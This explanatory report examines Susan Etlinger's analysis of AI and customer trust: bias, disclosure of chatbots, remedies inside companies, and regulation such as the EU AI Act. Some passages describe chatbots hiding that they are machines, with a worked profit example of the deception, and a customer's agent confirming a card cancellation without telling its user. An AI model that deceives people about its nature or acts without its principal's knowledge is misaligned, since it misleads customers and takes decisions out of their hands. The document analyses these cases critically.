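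It also needs enough people to take those cases. Klarna, the Swedish payments company, relied heavily on AI for customer service. According to *AI and the CXO* (2026), from the Swiss business school IMD, this cut costs but gave customers a worse experience, and Klarna had to bring back human staff for complex and emotionally sensitive problems. IMD gives no figures, and one company can't show how often this happens. But Klarna's eventual division of work is close to the one in the 2020 briefing, where Etlinger and Muñoz expected assistants to free service staff for urgent and complicated cases. A company that treats the freed time purely as a saving has nobody to help those customers. If 300 of every 1,000 customers need a person and the company has kept enough staff for 100, the other 200 wait or give up.

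Assistants have also begun to act on needs that customers haven't stated. IMD describes an assistant, launched by Delta Air Lines in 2025, that offers passengers new bookings when their travel is disrupted. This is close to what Etlinger meant by implicit intent. It works well when the airline and the passenger want the same thing, but the passenger might prefer a refund and a seat on another airline, which Delta has little reason to suggest.

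Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots act for the customer rather than the company, so they could make that suggestion. They also compete for the role of trusted ally that Altimeter wanted companies to fill. When a customer's agent contacts the bank about a lost card, the name, colour and sense of humour of the bank's assistant stop mattering, because no person sees them. Confirmation matters more, because if the bank's assistant asks whether to cancel the card, the agent may say yes without telling the customer. The bank therefore has to decide which questions the customer must answer herself.

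## What risks to customers' trust did she identify, and what remedies did she propose?

Etlinger's fullest discussion of customers' trust is in *The Customer Experience of AI* (2017), which describes four ways that AI changes people's dealings with companies. She explained her reasoning in *AI Needs a Code of Ethics*, an interview published by the customer-service company TTEC. She said that people know how to behave and what to expect in a shop, but that software now sits between them and the company and needs standards of behaviour too.

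### Four changes for the customer

Suppose a car insurer has replaced its agents with a chatbot and a pricing model. A driver who has never had an accident finds that her premium has risen from $900 to $1,200 a year.

Etlinger called one of the changes a new interaction model. The driver who used to phone an agent now types to a chatbot. She may not realise that it is a machine, or know whether mentioning her new night job in passing will affect her price.

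Another change combines information asymmetry with amplified bias. Insurers used to worry that drivers knew more about how carefully they drove than the insurer did. Now an insurer with records on millions of drivers may know more about a driver's risk than the driver, who sees only a single number. If the records reflect past discrimination, the insurer's model can apply it to every customer at once, whereas a prejudiced agent affects only his or her own customers.

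Car insurers have long set prices with formulas that customers never saw, but their staff could look up the rule. With a black box model that combines hundreds of variables, even the staff may be unable to explain a driver's price, and the driver can't tell whether to correct a mistake, drive less or switch insurers.

The last change is that it is unclear how customers can get redress. The driver could once argue with an agent, but now the insurer may blame the software supplier, which may blame the firm that sold it the data.

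Etlinger proposed five principles in response. The table gives the definitions from her TTEC interview and applies them to the premium.

| Principle | Definition | What the insurer would do |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | Clear, useful and satisfying, even delightful | Give a quick quote that shows what the policy covers |
| Empathy and respect | Understands and respects explicit and implicit needs | Offer a cheaper plan to a driver who asks to pay monthly because she is short of money |
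| Trust | Transparent, secure and consistent | Tell her that a model set the price, protect her data, and quote the same price tomorrow |
| Fairness and safety | Free of bias that could harm people or the organisation | Check that drivers of one race don't pay more than equally risky drivers of another |
| Accountability | Clear escalation and governance, with recourse for unhappy customers | Give her a way to reach someone who can correct the price |

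Fairness is the hardest to apply. Suppose drivers in one district cost the insurer an average of $1,000 a year in claims, and the same number of drivers in another district cost $700. If the insurer charges each district its average cost, a careful driver in the first district pays for her neighbours' accidents. If most of her neighbours belong to an ethnic minority, that minority pays more. A single price of $850 removes the gap, but charges drivers in the second district more than their average cost. Either way of pricing could count as biased, and Etlinger's definition doesn't show which one the insurer should choose.

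### The evidence on bias

Her main evidence that data carries bias was *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016). A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings are close together. In one built from Google News articles, the researchers measured where each occupation fell on a line between "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were nearest the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were nearest the "he" end. Etlinger put both lists of occupations on her 2019 slides.

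The researchers then asked US crowd workers which occupations were stereotypically male or female. The answers had a correlation of 0.51 with the positions on the line, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers also used software to generate 150 she–he pairs, and ten people judged each pair. At least half of the judges rated 29 pairs as stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon, and 72 as appropriate, such as queen and king. A second embedding, trained on web pages using a different method, placed the occupations in much the same order.

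Etlinger's 2017 report calls Word2Vec a data set, but Word2Vec is a method for learning word representations from text. The data set was the news articles. If the stereotype is in the text, a new method won't help a company much in fixing a biased system.

The analogy in the study's title is weaker evidence than the occupation lists. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, pointed out that the usual software can't return any of the words in the question, so it couldn't complete "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "computer programmer". When they removed the restriction, it did. The lists don't depend on the restriction, though, and Nissim and her co-authors agree that embeddings contain human biases.

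Such a bias is also hard to remove. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed deleting the gender component from words that should be neutral. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that this mostly hid the bias, because they could still recover it from the distances between those words.

None of this measures harm to a customer. Etlinger also cited the Gender Shades project, which is stronger evidence because it shows the size of the gap in error rates between two groups. According to the American Marketing Association, software from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii correctly identified the gender of white men 99% of the time but misidentified the gender of as many as 35% of darker-skinned women.

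In the executive guide, Etlinger also pointed to a "steady stream of news about the risks of AI". Like Altimeter's interviews, headlines can prove that a kind of failure exists but not how common it is, because nobody reports on the systems that worked. They may also miss patterns that no single customer can see, such as an insurer overcharging one group by 4%. Some headlines describe successful tests. Etlinger told TTEC that the way kangaroos hop had confused Volvo's driverless cars, but she added that Volvo was testing in different regions to find such problems.

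Current language models still show gender bias, but its direction is harder to predict. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked successive versions of the open model OLMo 3 to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts didn't give the worker's gender. By the last stage of training, the odds that the worker was a woman were 3.14 times those in the base model. That would raise the share of women from 50% to 76% if half the characters had been women at the start. But the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted.

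In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) gave ten models phrases that a stereotypical boy or girl might write. Two models attributed boyish phrases to girls more often than girlish phrases to boys, three did the opposite, and five showed no significant difference. An insurer that changes its AI supplier could therefore reverse a bias without noticing. Neither study tested prices, so the insurer would have to test its own system.

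### Disclosure and Google Duplex

In 2018 Google previewed Duplex, an assistant that makes phone calls for its user. It booked a hair appointment, using enough "ums" and "ahs" to sound like a person. "There's an ethical issue there," Etlinger told the American Marketing Association. She said people may be chatty because they want to build a relationship, then feel exposed or feel they have wasted their time when they learn they were talking to a machine. But she also noted that some people thought disclosure didn't or shouldn't matter, while others thought it "matters hugely".

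Some of that disagreement probably comes from people imagining different calls. Few customers care whether a machine read out their bank balance. But the hairdresser's receptionist never chose to use Duplex, and might want to know whether Google was keeping a recording. Disclosing by default takes only a few seconds for customers who don't care, and it gives the receptionist a choice. Etlinger and Muñoz warned in *The Conversational Brand* that companies could lose trust if they didn't disclose proactively.

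### Voices, microphones and abuse

The same briefing covers risks specific to digital assistants. Voice agents may not understand some dialects and accents, and may have more trouble understanding women, elderly people and people with disabilities. More varied training data might not fix this. Joan Palmiter Bajorek, a researcher at the voice technology company VERSA, told Etlinger and Muñoz that even a system trained on 80% female data might not understand women and men equally well, because the software favours louder, lower-frequency sound.

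Etlinger and Muñoz recommended extensive testing on different groups of customers. An overall average can hide poor results for one group. If a voice agent understands 96.7% of requests from nine-tenths of its users and 80% from the rest, its overall score is about 95%. A bank that looked only at that score would not notice that a tenth of its users have to repeat about one request in five.

Devices that listen create a privacy problem for bystanders as well as owners. A phone that listens only while someone presses a button picks up less than a speaker waiting for its wake word. Guests in the room may not know the speaker is there, and they haven't agreed to its terms of use. Etlinger and Muñoz wanted stricter standards for assistants in health care, education, finance and employment than for those in entertainment.

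The last risk Etlinger and Muñoz identified was abuse from users. A 2019 UNESCO report took its title, *I'd Blush if I Could*, from Siri's former reply to a sexist insult. Apple later changed the reply to say that Siri didn't know how to respond. Jonathan Foster, who managed content for Microsoft, told Etlinger and Muñoz that "a non-response is still a response", and that laughing off abuse may endorse it. They advised companies to decide which behaviour they won't accept and to script replies in advance. This gives a company a consistent position, but they offered no evidence about which reply makes people stop.

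### Remedies inside the company

Altimeter's 2017 report groups its work under culture and community, design, data and methodology, and governance. The 2019 guide and slides are more specific about who should do what.

Many software teams use agile development, working in short cycles with one list of conditions for starting a task and another for calling it finished. Etlinger recommended adding an ethics check to both lists and holding a review afterwards. If the insurer's team wanted to add postcodes to its pricing model, it would first discuss who might pay more. It would then compare premiums across groups before the release and review complaints later.

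Problems are cheaper to fix at that stage than after a launch, but the team is checking its own work and probably has a deadline. Etlinger also recommends ethics audits in her slides, and she told TTEC that companies could audit for bias as they do for other risks. An auditor from another department has less reason than the team to approve a doubtful feature.

The guide also tells data scientists to look for variables that can stand in for race, such as a US zip code. They can do this by testing how accurately the other variables predict a customer's race. If they predict it well, deleting race from the model does little to prevent discrimination. The insurer can then compare what drivers of different races pay when their claims records are similar. Both checks require data on race, which the insurer may not have. Etlinger warned about putting protected characteristics into a model, but didn't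 discuss the need to keep that data for testing the model.

For the black box problem, she suggested that products alert users to ambiguous results or low confidence. A car insurer, for example, could have an employee review a price if its records contained few similar drivers. Explanations also have to be useful to the customer. A driver who is told "Your yearly mileage rose from 8,000 to 14,000, which added $180" can correct the mileage if it is wrong, but couldn't do so from a list of the model's 300 variables.

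A product can also prompt people to notice their own bias. Etlinger's slides describe how Airbnb asked hosts who had turned down a guest to block those dates, since it assumed the property was unavailable. If a host didn't, Airbnb asked why. A host who rejected the guest because of race then has to invent an excuse, while one with an honest reason can answer in a few seconds.

The guide recommends rewarding staff for ethical behaviour and protecting salespeople who warn that a customer may misuse a product. To track results without standard metrics, it suggests that companies check whether teams follow the ethics recommendations, whether ethics sets the product apart, and whether customers mention it as a reason for trust. These checks measure activity and reputation, so an insurer could do well on all of them while overcharging a minority. Her planning questions are better because they cover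 whether some groups are disproportionately affected. The insurer could also track how often customers win appeals, though a low number might mean either accurate prices or a useless appeals process.

### Do ethics and growth conflict?

Etlinger wrote that AI ethics is "by no means a zero-sum game" between growth and ethics. Taken literally, this means only that one doesn't always gain exactly what the other loses, so the two can still often conflict. She also made the stronger claim that trust would be key to growth.

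There is a reasonable case for this. A customer who feels cheated may leave, and Alphabet and Microsoft had warned investors that flawed AI could hurt their business. Good controls may also let a company attempt more. The University of Notre Dame quotes a panellist at a 2025 discussion of responsible AI: "The better the brakes, the faster the train." SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* finds higher returns at organisations that invest in responsible AI. But SAS sells AI software and, as with AI maturity, the profits may have come before the investment.

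Surveys suggest that customers are uneasy about how companies use AI. Willing (2026) reports in *Why Bad AI Rollouts Break Customer Trust* that Qualtrics found only 29% of consumers worldwide trust organisations to use AI responsibly. In Salesforce's *State of the AI Connected Customer*, an undated survey of more than 16,000 consumers and business buyers, 72% of customers said it was important to know whether they were communicating with an AI agent. Qualtrics sells customer-feedback software, and Salesforce sells AI agents and sponsored Etlinger's guide, so both benefit when companies worry about trust. Respondents could also say disclosure was important without having to give anything up for it.

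Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from chatbots or people. Undisclosed chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Telling customers before the conversation that the caller was a chatbot cut purchases by more than 79.7%, which left the chatbots selling about a fifth less than the inexperienced workers. Customers who knew were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the disclosure came later in the call or the customer had prior experience with AI.

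Late disclosure protects sales partly because customers learn they are dealing with a machine only when it matters less. The size of the loss in sales is also a reason to disclose, since it shows that most buyers would have acted differently had they known. Customers are entitled to prefer a human salesperson even if the preference comes from a prejudice against competent machines, as Luo and colleagues argue.

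Disclosure is not always so damaging. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, tested calls to 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing the chatbot's identity at the start reduced the chance of a response by about 11%. Drivers may have been more tolerant because the calls offered them work. Adding filler words and interjections, like those in Duplex, improved results even when the chatbot disclosed its identity. It also made drivers more willing to share information, so a company can disclose that it is using a machine and still get people to reveal more. In advertising, *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* even found that disclosing ChatGPT's help had a positive effect.

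Whether honesty pays therefore depends on how many customers discover the deception and what their future business is worth. Suppose a bot calls 1,000 existing customers and sells to 100 if it doesn't say it's a bot, or to 20 if it does, at a profit of $50 per sale. Hiding the bot earns an extra $4,000, which the company keeps if nobody finds out. If 50 customers discover the deception and leave, the company loses money overall only if each would have brought in more than $80 in future profit.

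Fair pricing can also lose the insurer customers. If it charges $850 in both districts, a rival that prices by district can offer $750 in the cheaper one and take those customers. The insurer is left with drivers who pay $850 but cost $1,000 to insure.

Etlinger acknowledged part of this conflict in her guide, writing that rewards for ethical behaviour "may run counter to standard incentive metrics, such as user engagement". She had told TTEC that incentives can't conflict with ethics or they won't work. A manager whose bonus depends on engagement has a reason to keep a manipulative feature, whatever the company's principles. Removing that reason may mean accepting less engagement.

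### Can regulation keep up?

All these remedies leave the company to judge itself. The American Marketing Association's article also quotes a 2017 report in which the AI Now Institute, a research group, called for ethical frameworks to "hold powerful industrial, governmental and military interests accountable". Law is one way to do that. It can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of being fair, because rivals can't undercut the insurer by pricing by district if no insurer is allowed to do so.

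One of Etlinger's 2019 slides claims that regulation, such as Europe's data protection law (GDPR) and California's privacy law, "will never be able to keep up with technology". Yet California had already passed a law on bots, SB 1001, in 2018, and it took effect in July 2019. It bans online bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote, so it would not cover a Duplex call to book a haircut. National Law Review's *When AI Feels Human* (2026) describes the law too broadly, as a general duty to disclose.

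The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August 2026, it has required companies that provide AI systems for direct interaction with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that the EU kept this date when it postponed other parts of the Act. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers two-way exchanges, not systems that only collect data or send automated responses. It applies to customer-service chatbots. The law firm CMS puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

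Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series* explains that the Commission's guidelines also cover agents that can deal with people while scheduling appointments. Duplex did this in its demonstration. The law came eight years later, which is slow, but the duty applies regardless of how the software works, whether it is a scripted bot or a language model, so lawmakers don't need to rewrite it for each new product.

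California's newer rules are patchier. SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and lets injured users sue. It excludes bots used solely for customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) reports that the state also postponed its law on labelling AI-generated content to August 2026.

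Etlinger's claim fits explanation and redress better than it fits disclosure. GDPR has let people in the EU contest some fully automated decisions since 2018, but the AI Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027, according to Houthoff's *AI Act*. Those rules cover pricing for life and health insurance. If the driver with the $1,200 premium lived in the EU, she would now have a right to know that the insurer's chatbot was a machine, but the high-risk rules wouldn't cover the price of her car insurance.
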